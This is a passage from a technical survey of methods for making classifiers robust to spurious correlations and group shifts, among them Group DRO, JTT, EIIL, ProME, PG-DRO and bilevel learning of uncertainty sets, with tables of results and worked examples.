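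The researchers first trained a network on each dataset by ERM and kept the version with the highest ordinary validation accuracy. This accuracy was misleadingly high because the validation images had the same bias as the training images. On the symmetric cancer data, validation accuracy was 99.0%, but accuracy was 55.3% on a balanced test set and 9.2% on the worst group.

They then tried to correct each network with five methods. The first two were Group DRO and last-layer retraining (DFR). The next two, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use group labels to find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute. P-ClArC removes this direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. The fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no group labels. It generates slightly altered images that change the network's answer,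 and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

The researchers ran the four methods that need group labels once with the true labels and once with labels from a procedure called SpRAy. SpRAy computes which features influenced the network's decision on each image and clusters images with similar explanations. Ideally, images on which the network used the shortcut form their own cluster. SpRAy gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. The table averages the results over datasets.

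| Method | Mean accuracy over groups, nine datasets, true labels | Worst group, nine datasets, true labels | Worst group, five datasets, true labels | Worst group, five datasets, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.7% | 22.3% | 22.3% | – |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% | 44.0% | 38.6% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% | 51.2% | 48.7% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% | 57.8% | 48.4% |
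| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1% | 63.4% | 64.1% | – |

Even with true labels, Group DRO fell far short of its results on larger datasets. On the symmetric blond-hair data, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 38.2% to 39.4%. This is partly because the researchers applied Group DRO and DFR to networks that in most cases already classified the minority training images correctly, so little loss was left to reduce. DFR normally uses separate data, but here it had to reuse training images, only 32 of them in most cases.

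CFKD's lead also needs qualification. In practice, its teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD received information about the right answer that the other methods lacked. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. The method failed on the asymmetric cancer data, where worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers couldn't tell why because they lacked the expertise to judge the generated tissue images.

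SpRAy worked almost perfectly on the squares. On the symmetric smile data, it assigned 30 images to a minority group that really had 10, and only a fifth of those 30 belonged there. On the blond-hair data, it produced no usable labels because the clusters tended to follow background colour instead of gender. On the symmetric cancer data, it picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which were of healthy tissue. The researchers hadn't planned the background-colour or black-bar patterns. Both may well be shortcuts, but there were no labels for them, so nobody could measure their effect.

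The successful clusters also depended on prior knowledge. Automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups, so the researchers tried many settings, plotted the results and outlined the clusters by hand. They doubt that someone who didn't already know the spurious attribute could have done the same.

The scarcity of minority images did as much damage when the researchers chose among trained models. They selected the settings of the four label-based methods by mean accuracy over the groups in the validation data. A group with two images can only have a measured accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%, and one changed answer moves the mean over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A model that is right half the time on a minority group has about a one in four chance of classifying both images correctly, so some poor models will look excellent in a search over many settings.

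Chance affected several results. On the symmetric squares, RR-ClArC had a mean group accuracy of 79.6% with true labels and 86.8% with SpRAy labels, although the two sets of labels were almost identical. On the symmetric smile data with SpRAy labels, the selected RR-ClArC model scored 57.0%, while another of the 20 best candidates would have come close to the 68.7% reached with true labels. RR-ClArC had produced a good correction despite the wrongly labelled training images, but selection on the validation images missed it. On the follicle data with SpRAy labels, choosing a model by validation accuracy worked about as well as choosing at random.

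Group DRO gave steadier results, probably because it had only one setting to tune and so fewer chances to fit the validation images by accident. The radius, cost function and groups used to define uncertainty sets are also settings, and a developer with two relevant validation images has little basis for choosing them.

### Asking people

Datasets leave out much of what people know about how the world varies. Hu and colleagues relied on this knowledge when they let the user choose the categories. Srivastava and colleagues instead collected it example by example, without asking anyone to list the possible shifts in advance.

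Their method has three steps:

1. Annotators see a training input x and its label y, and write in their own words what else might explain the label. For a slim patient with heart disease, one might write "smoker".
2. Software converts the answers into vectors, so that explanations with similar meanings lie close together. These vectors stand in for the unrecorded cause c.
3. Training minimises the worst-case loss over all subpopulations of the pairs (x, c) that make up at least a fraction α of the data.

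The adversary can make smokers, or slim smokers in particular, more common. It can't single out individual examples that the model gets wrong, and neither can the adversary in the covariate-shift method of Duchi and colleagues. The trained model uses only x, so nobody has to annotate new cases.

The method rests on the assumption described earlier, that the distribution of the label stays fixed given both the input and the missing cause:

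$$p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x,c)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x,c).$$

The test distribution must also be one of the subpopulations that α allows. Annotators don't have to name the true cause exactly. The researchers prove a bound on the extra worst-case risk that imperfect annotations cause. This bound is small if similar annotations correspond to similar true causes and the annotations contain little noise. The noise term is divided by α, so noise matters more when the developer wants to protect smaller subpopulations.

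The first test with annotators used 4,000 handwritten digits. Each training image had a 10% chance of being turned upside down and a 10% chance of being partly hidden, while every test image was upside down. Crowd workers saw each image with its label and described what they thought had happened to it. A linear classifier reached 43% accuracy with ERM, 41% to 43% with two other forms of DRO, 48% with the workers' descriptions and 52% with the true transformations.

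The second experiment used 2,000 records of police stops in New York, 80% from Manhattan and 20% from Brooklyn. The task was to predict from the officers' stated reasons whether a stop led to an arrest. All the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers read a description of each stop and its outcome, then suggested what had led to that outcome. Accuracy was 60.5% with ERM and 62% with the workers' suggestions. Giving the method the true location added just under four points in most settings.

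The researchers report gains of 5% to 10% on the digits and 1.5% to 5% on the police stops. The gains from the workers' answers were at the lower end of both ranges. The content of the answers mattered, because shuffling them among the examples removed the gains in both tests. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of answers shuffled.

But annotators' answers can cause two opposite problems. If annotators overlook a cause that changes, the condition fails and the set may not contain the test distribution. If their answers restate the label, the condition holds trivially, but shifting c then amounts to shifting the label. The set then consists of all subpopulations of whole examples, which is known to be pessimistic. Lin and colleagues prove a related result for ZIN, whose first condition fails if the auxiliary variable reveals the label.

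Annotators have to see the label, because a simulation by Srivastava and colleagues showed no gain in robustness when the causes were drawn from the input alone. In the police data, the annotators saw the arrest outcome, so their annotations may have partly conveyed it. A model that predicted the borough from the officers' reasons was right 61.3% of the time. Adding the annotators' words raised this to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome raised it to 65.9%.

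The workers were also guessing about events they hadn't witnessed. They cited racism, drugs and gangs, but their answers may reflect either real differences between the boroughs or common beliefs about them. Rotation was easy to identify because anyone can see that a digit is upside down, but few crowd workers shown a chest X-ray would suggest that the position of a metal token might matter.

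## Inferring the set from data

A developer without group records or annotators can try to infer the groups. Inputs and labels alone can't show which feature is stable, so every such method adds either an assumption about the spurious feature or extra data, such as a few group labels, pictures of the spurious attribute, or unlabelled photos from where people will use the model.

### A first model's mistakes

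Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs no group labels for the training examples. It has three steps:

1. Train a model by ERM for a fixed number of epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a second model by ERM, counting each collected example u times.

JTT assumes that the first model relies on the spurious feature, so that its mistakes are the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Training of the first model has to stop early, before it fits every training example and leaves no mistakes to collect.

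The table shows what JTT would collect from the 10,000 photos of the four-group example. The mixed classifier mostly uses the bird's shape. In the last row, a random 10% of the labels are wrong.

| First model | Photos collected | Mismatched photos among them |
|---|---|---|
| Background classifier | 500 | 500 (100%) |
| Mixed classifier | 670 | 100 (15%) |
| Shape classifier | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Background classifier, 10% wrong labels | 1,400 | 450 (32%) |

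If the first model is the background classifier, JTT finds exactly the mismatched photos. In the second round, the background classifier's weighted number of mistakes is 500u and the shape classifier's is 950 + 50u, so ERM selects the shape classifier once u exceeds about 2.1. A divergence ball upweights the mistakes of whichever model is being evaluated, including the shape classifier's own 1,000. JTT keeps the extra weight on the first model's mistakes, which is why it can favour the shape classifier when the ball can't.

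If the first model is the shape classifier, JTT collects birds with misleading shapes. The weighted error totals are then 1,000u for the shape classifier and 450 + 50u for the background classifier, so the background classifier has the lower total at every u, and the gap widens as u increases.

Wrong labels make u harder to choose. A reversed classifier predicts "landbird" on water and "waterbird" on land. With clean labels, it beats the shape classifier only when u exceeds 171. With 10% wrong labels, 950 of the 1,400 collected photos are mislabelled, and the reversed classifier does so once u exceeds about 8.6. The useful range of u shrinks from 2.1–171 to 1.8–8.6, and the developer cannot locate it from the unlabelled groups.

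### The split that most violates invariance

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), also starts from a first model f. It looks for the division of the training data into two environments that makes f look least stable. To measure stability, it uses the penalty from invariant risk minimisation (IRM),

$$\sum_{e}\Big(\frac{\partial}{\partial\alpha}R_e(\alpha f)\Big|_{\alpha=1}\Big)^2,$$

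where R_e is the loss in environment e and α scales the model's outputs up or down. The derivative is zero if rescaling the outputs wouldn't lower the loss in that environment. IRM minimises this penalty over models for given environments, whereas EIIL maximises it over environments for a given model.

Suppose the background classifier is 95% confident in every answer. With the logistic loss, the derivative is about −0.15 for each photo it gets right and 2.80 for each photo it gets wrong. These average to zero over all the photos because the confidence matches the accuracy, so a random split gives a penalty near zero. The penalty is highest, at about 7.8, when one environment contains all the correct answers and the other all the mistakes. EIIL therefore finds the same 500 photos as JTT.

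IRM then selects a feature that predicts the label equally well in both environments. The background is always right in one and always wrong in the other, while the shape is right 90% of the time in both, so IRM uses the shape.

Starting from the shape classifier gives the opposite result. The shape predicts the bird correctly on every photo in one environment and on none in the other, while the background matches the bird on 95% of photos in both, so IRM would discard the shape and keep the background. EIIL assumes that whatever the first model relies on is spurious. In the coloured-digit tests by Lin and colleagues, this assumption held when shape was the stable feature and failed when colour was.

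### Group labels in the validation data

Neither method uses group labels in training, but both usually need them to choose settings. Yang, Liu and colleagues note in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation* that methods of this kind use a group-labelled validation set to tune their settings and pick the final model, and that this is crucial to the methods' results.

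*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023) compiles results for JTT with group labels on different fractions of the validation set. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% with the whole validation set labelled and 86.9% with a tenth of it labelled, but 76.0% with only 5%. On CelebA it did not fall, probably because 5% of that validation set is still 988 faces.

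Some methods avoid group labels altogether. GEORGE clusters the first model's features within each class and treats the clusters as groups, which assumes that the groups form separate clusters. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it matched Group DRO on a version of coloured MNIST, where colours are easy to separate, but reached only 54.9% on CelebA. XRM trains two networks on separate parts of the training data and looks for examples that each network confidently misclassifies in the part it wasn't trained on.

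*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most recent comparison. The table shows worst-group accuracy (%) for some of the methods. SSA learns to predict the spurious attribute from group-labelled validation data, then runs Group DRO on the predicted groups. DFR retrains only the last layer.

| Method | Training group labels | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
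|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with Group DRO | No | None | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| EIIL | No | Choosing settings | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| JTT | No | Choosing settings | 86.7 | 81.1 | 69.3 |
| SSA | No | Fitting and choosing | 89.0 | 89.8 | 69.9 |
| DFR | No | Fitting and choosing | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | No | Fitting and choosing | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |
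| Group DRO | Yes | Choosing settings | 91.4 | 88.9 | 70.0 |

All figures except ProME's come from earlier publications with their own protocols, so small differences mean little. Still, several methods that don't use group labels on the training data now come close to Group DRO or exceed it.

ProME infers its groups from the network it is training. After a few epochs of ordinary training, it averages the features φ(x) of each class to get a prototype μ. Each example's margin is the similarity of its features to the prototype of its own class minus their similarity to the other prototype:

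$$s(x,y)=\cos(\phi(x),\mu_y)-\cos(\phi(x),\mu_{1-y}).$$

ProME puts the half of the examples with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in another. It then continues training with the IRM penalty and a penalty on the variance of the loss between the two halves. Finally, it refits the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-balanced validation data and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on that data.

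Wang and colleagues prove that low margins identify mismatched examples under certain conditions. Suppose the features, with their sign flipped for one of the classes, have the form u + Qv + noise. In the bird example, u would come from the bird and v from the background, with Q = 1 for matched photos and Q = −1 for mismatched ones. If the difference between the prototypes is αu + βv, with u and v at right angles and α and β positive, the average margin of mismatched photos is lower by 2β‖v‖². If the noise in the direction of that difference always stays below β‖v‖² in magnitude, every mismatched photo has a lower margin than every matched one. The result requires β to be positive, meaning that the first rounds of training have picked up the background.

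Even then, the split is coarse. In the four-group example, the low-margin half would contain all 500 mismatched photos but also 4,500 matched ones, making it only 10% mismatched. The reported mismatched share for Waterbirds is 68%, but this seems to describe the test images plotted in the paper. Only 5% of the training images are mismatched, so at most 10% of any half of the training set can be mismatched.

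This coarseness also weakens their guarantee for the real groups. Under the guarantee, the worst group's error is at most the higher of the two halves' errors plus ρ, where ρ is the largest total variation distance between a real group and the half nearest to it. The 250 waterbirds on land would make up 5% of the low-margin half, which gives a ρ of 0.95, so the bound on the worst group's error would be at least 95%.

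The experiments suggest that the inferred split has little effect on accuracy once the last layer is refitted. On Waterbirds, four variants of the method had worst-group accuracies between 69.0% and 81.2% before refitting, and between 90.3% and 91.6% afterwards. Removing the two penalties, and with them the split's influence on training, gave 90.7%. Splitting by loss instead of margin gave the highest figure. Refitting the last layer of the same ProME network gave an accuracy of 92.5% with validation data, but 73.8% with balanced training data. The gap was only 1.8 points on CelebA, whose smallest training group is much larger.

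ProME's 6.5-point lead on CivilComments is harder to explain. The split is probably not the reason, because the variants differed by only 0.34 points there after refitting, though with a shorter training schedule. Choosing among several refitted networks may contribute, since it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.9% to between 89.3% and 89.9%.

### Soft groups and concept sets

If a developer can name the spurious attribute, a small sample labelled with that attribute can be used to infer the groups of the other training examples. Ghosal and Li's method, PG-DRO, trains a second classifier on such a sample to predict the attribute, then applies it to all the training data. PG-DRO keeps the predicted probabilities, whereas other methods assign each example to its most likely group and so discard the classifier's uncertainty. For example, a photo of a waterbird on a beach may show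 both land and water. If the classifier gives the photo a 60% chance of having a land background, PG-DRO counts 0.6 of it towards waterbirds on land and 0.4 towards waterbirds on water.

Let Q_ig be the probability that example i belongs to group g, and let ñ_g be the sum of these probabilities over all examples. Training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \Big\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\Big\},$$

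where the last term is the adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues introduced. If every probability is 0 or 1, this is ordinary Group DRO. The uncertainty set again contains all mixtures of the groups, but the groups now overlap.

Replacing hard groups with soft ones raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 88.0% to 91.0% when the predictor was trained on the full validation set, and from 87.5% to 89.2% when it was trained on 5% of that set. The gains on CelebA were similar in most settings, but with one way of training the predictor, both kinds of group gave 89.8%. A variant whose predictor needed no group-labelled images reached 89.4% on Waterbirds.

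The predicted groups don't have to be very accurate. Suppose the predictor in the four-group example gets the background wrong on a random 5% of photos. Half of the photos it assigns to "waterbird on land" would then show waterbirds on water, because that group is 19 times as large. The background classifier's error in this predicted group would fall from 100% to 50%, still far above the shape classifier's 10%. Group DRO would keep selecting the shape classifier until the predictor was wrong on about 32% of photos. Errors that depend on the bird are more dangerous, because a predictor that outputs "water" for every waterbird would leave the group "waterbird on land" empty. Ghosal and Li reduce this risk by sampling the labelled examples according to how common their groups are.

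Yang and colleagues replaced the labelled sample with a concept set, a collection of pictures that show the spurious attribute and can be unrelated to the task. For Waterbirds, they used an image generator to make 50 pictures of land backgrounds and 50 of water. They passed these through a network trained by ERM and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features, which gave a direction from water to land. They measured how closely each bird photo's features pointed in that direction, divided the photos into two clusters by this score and ran Group DRO on the inferred groups. They also used inferred groups to choose the final model, so no photo in the dataset needed a group label.

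Worst-group accuracy was 88.8% on Waterbirds and 88.0% on CelebA, close to Group DRO with true labels. On average, only about 76% of the images the method assigned to a Waterbirds attribute had it, which fits the calculation above.

The method assumes that the developer knows the attribute and how it looks in the data. The prompts for Waterbirds named bamboo trees, broadleaf trees, ocean and lake, which are the backgrounds the dataset's makers used. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.1% when the prompts named a "landbird habitat" and a "waterbird habitat" instead, and to 53.1%, below ERM's 62.6%, when they named just a land or water background. The number of pictures mattered less, and four were enough to beat GEORGE.

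### Unlabelled photos from the test distribution

Sometimes a developer has photos from the place where people will use the model but no labels for them. These photos show which inputs will be common but not how inputs relate to labels there. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, build an uncertainty set that treats these two parts separately. They assume K labelled sources, such as K different parks, and fit a classifier to each. With p̂_k(y | x) for the probabilities that classifier k gives, the set is

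$$Q=\Big\{q:\ q(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\hat p_k(y\mid x),\ \ \|\beta-\bar\beta\|\le\varepsilon_2,\ \ W_\infty(q_X,\hat p_X)\le\varepsilon_1\Big\}.$$

Here p̂_X is the collection of unlabelled test photos and q_X is the distribution of inputs under q. The weights β are non-negative and sum to 1, and β̄ is a starting point, such as equal weights. The radius ε₁ lets the adversary alter the test photos' features slightly, in case the sample is too small to be representative. The radius ε₂ limits how far the adversary can favour some sources over others.

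During training, the K classifiers together give each test photo a soft label, such as 70% waterbird. The adversary alters the photo's features to raise the model's loss and shifts β towards the classifiers whose predictions differ most from the model's. The model is then updated to bring its prediction closer to the soft label. This works only if some mixture of the sources has the right relation between inputs and labels. If every source classifier labels a photo "landbird", every mixture of them does too.

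Each experiment had only one source, so the researchers drew ten random subsamples from it, each a fifth of its size, and treated them as separate sources. For the spurious-correlation tests, they trained on three of a dataset's four groups and tested on the fourth, a minority group. Accuracy on that group rose from 48.4% with ERM to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 35.5% to 85.0% on CelebA, but only from 0.9% to 7.5% on coloured MNIST. Random subsamples of coloured MNIST all have nearly the same link between colour and label, so classifiers trained on them probably make the same mistakes.

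Kim and colleagues obtained these good results by choosing both radii with a small set of labelled test examples, ten per class. When they chose the radii without labelled test examples, accuracy was 83.3% on Waterbirds and 76.0% on CelebA. More importantly, every image in a group has the same label. A model that classified every image as a waterbird would have scored 100% on waterbirds on land, so these figures alone don't show that the model could still recognise landbirds.

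### Learning the radii and the groups

Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, fit the uncertainty set to data. They start from the hierarchical set of Jo and colleagues, who derived the radius ε_g of each group's Wasserstein ball from a single tuned number. Shen and colleagues instead let an algorithm adjust each radius during training.

The training loss can't guide this adjustment, because a larger radius never lowers the worst-case loss, so minimising that loss would shrink every radius to zero. The radii therefore have to be judged on data held out from training, which leads to a problem with two levels. The lower level trains the network's last layer W against the worst case over the current set:

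$$W^*=\arg\min_W\ \max_q\ \Big[\sum_{g=1}^{G} q_g L_g^{\text{train}}(W,\theta,\varepsilon_g)-\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\Big(q_g-\frac1G\Big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2\Big].$$

The upper level adjusts everything else to lower the loss of the worst validation group:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\eta,\,\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_G}\ \max_g\ L_g^{\text{val}}(W^*,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2.$$

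Here θ stands for the rest of the network, q_g for the weight on group g, and λ for the strength of the penalty on large parameters. The validation loss uses the unaltered validation examples. A radius grows only if training against a wider ball helps the worst validation group.

The variable η sets the penalty on unequal group weights. If four groups have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0, the adversary's weights are 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 when η = 2, and 0, 0, 0.30 and 0.70 when η = 1. At η = 0 all the weight goes to the worst group, as in Group DRO, and as η grows the weights approach equality.

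Solving the lower level completely after every change to the upper one would take too long. Shen and colleagues instead add a penalty to the upper objective and adjust all the variables together in one training run. The penalty is the gap between the highest loss the adversary could reach against W and the lowest loss any last layer could reach against q. This gap is never negative, and it is zero only when W and q solve the lower level. For two classes, they also use the exact worst-case fall in each example's margin, whereas Jo and colleagues altered the features with a single gradient step.

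They bound how well the resulting model does on new data. Let n_train and n_val be the sizes of the smallest training and validation groups, and let k be the number of settings fitted at the upper level. With high probability, the model's worst-group loss exceeds that of any fixed reference model by at most the sum of three terms, up to constants:

- a sampling error of √(log G / n_train) + √(log G / n_val);
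- the smallest value, over the allowed settings, of (λ + η) + 1/(λη n_train);
- a cost for fitting the settings of √(k log ρ / n_val), where ρ measures how strongly the trained model reacts to a change in them.

The middle term expresses a trade-off. Large values of λ and η pull the solution away from the worst-group optimum, while small values let a single training example change it a lot. A grid search with M combinations has a similar error from fitting, about √(log M / n_val), but can miss good values between the grid points.

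With four groups and a radius for each, k is 6. The smallest validation group in the main CelebA test has 172 faces, so √(k/n_val) is about 0.19 before constants. With two validation images in the smallest group, as in the tests by Delzer and Bender, it would be 1.7, making the bound useless. This simple version also leaves out θ. The researchers extend their analysis to include it, but if millions of network weights count among the fitted settings, a bound of this form is nearly useless with 172 faces.

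The bound also assumes that a group's training, validation and test examples come from the same distribution. The experiments violated this assumption by design. The table gives worst-group accuracy (%) on three datasets in which both the group proportions and the data within the smallest group changed.

| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
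| Hierarchical set, fixed radii | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Two-level training, no balls | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Two-level training, one radius from a grid search | 72.3 | 82.5 | 54.7 |
| Two-level training, one learned radius | 74.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Two-level training, a learned radius for each group | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

On CelebA, learned radii beat the fixed hierarchical set by more than 10 points, but learning the radii explains almost none of this gain. With the same two-level training, a radius chosen by grid search scored only 0.3 points lower, a difference of less than one face in a test group of 116. On CivilComments, two-level training without any balls did slightly better than with a learned radius for each group. Much of the improvement probably comes from fitting most of the network to the validation groups, which the two methods at the top of the table use only to choose settings.

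The contents of the validation data also differed between the tests. In coloured MNIST, the researchers rotated the smallest group's images by 90 degrees in both the validation and the test data, because results had varied widely between runs when only the test images were rotated, and they saw little point in tuning on unrotated ones. The algorithm could therefore fit its set to the same shift that appeared in the test data. In CelebA, as in the original test by Jo and colleagues, blond men wore glasses only in the test data, so the validation data contained no examples of the shift. The validation loss could show that some robustness to altered features helped with unfamiliar faces, but not how much robustness glasses would require. The CelebA result is thus better evidence that a learned set can cover an unseen shift, though it concerns only one attribute and 116 faces.

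One run of the two-level method replaces the search over 16 combinations of settings that the fixed hierarchical set needed. On CelebA, that run took 129 seconds, compared with 3,145 seconds for a single run of the fixed set. On coloured MNIST, it took 6,674 seconds, about as long as all 16 runs of the fixed set together.

The other version of the method learns the groups instead of the radii. It takes the soft groups of Ghosal and Li and moves the attribute predictor to the upper level, where the algorithm adjusts it to lower the worst-group validation loss. A penalty keeps the predicted group sizes close to those in a small labelled sample. For CelebA, this sample and the labelled validation data made up 15% of the original validation set, so together they would include about 26 blond men.

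Without group labels for the training data, this version had a worst-group accuracy of 76.7% on the shifted CelebA, compared with 66.7% for the original soft groups, 51.4% for XRM and 25.0% for ERM. On CivilComments it reached 68.2%, higher than any version that used training group labels. Without the penalty, the predictor often identified the attribute poorly, but worst-group validation accuracy fell much less. The learned groups are therefore better understood as weights that help on the validation data than as estimates of group membership.

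Shen and colleagues also tried learning radii and soft groups together. On coloured MNIST, every radius shrank to zero whatever its starting value, and forcing the radii to stay positive lowered validation accuracy.
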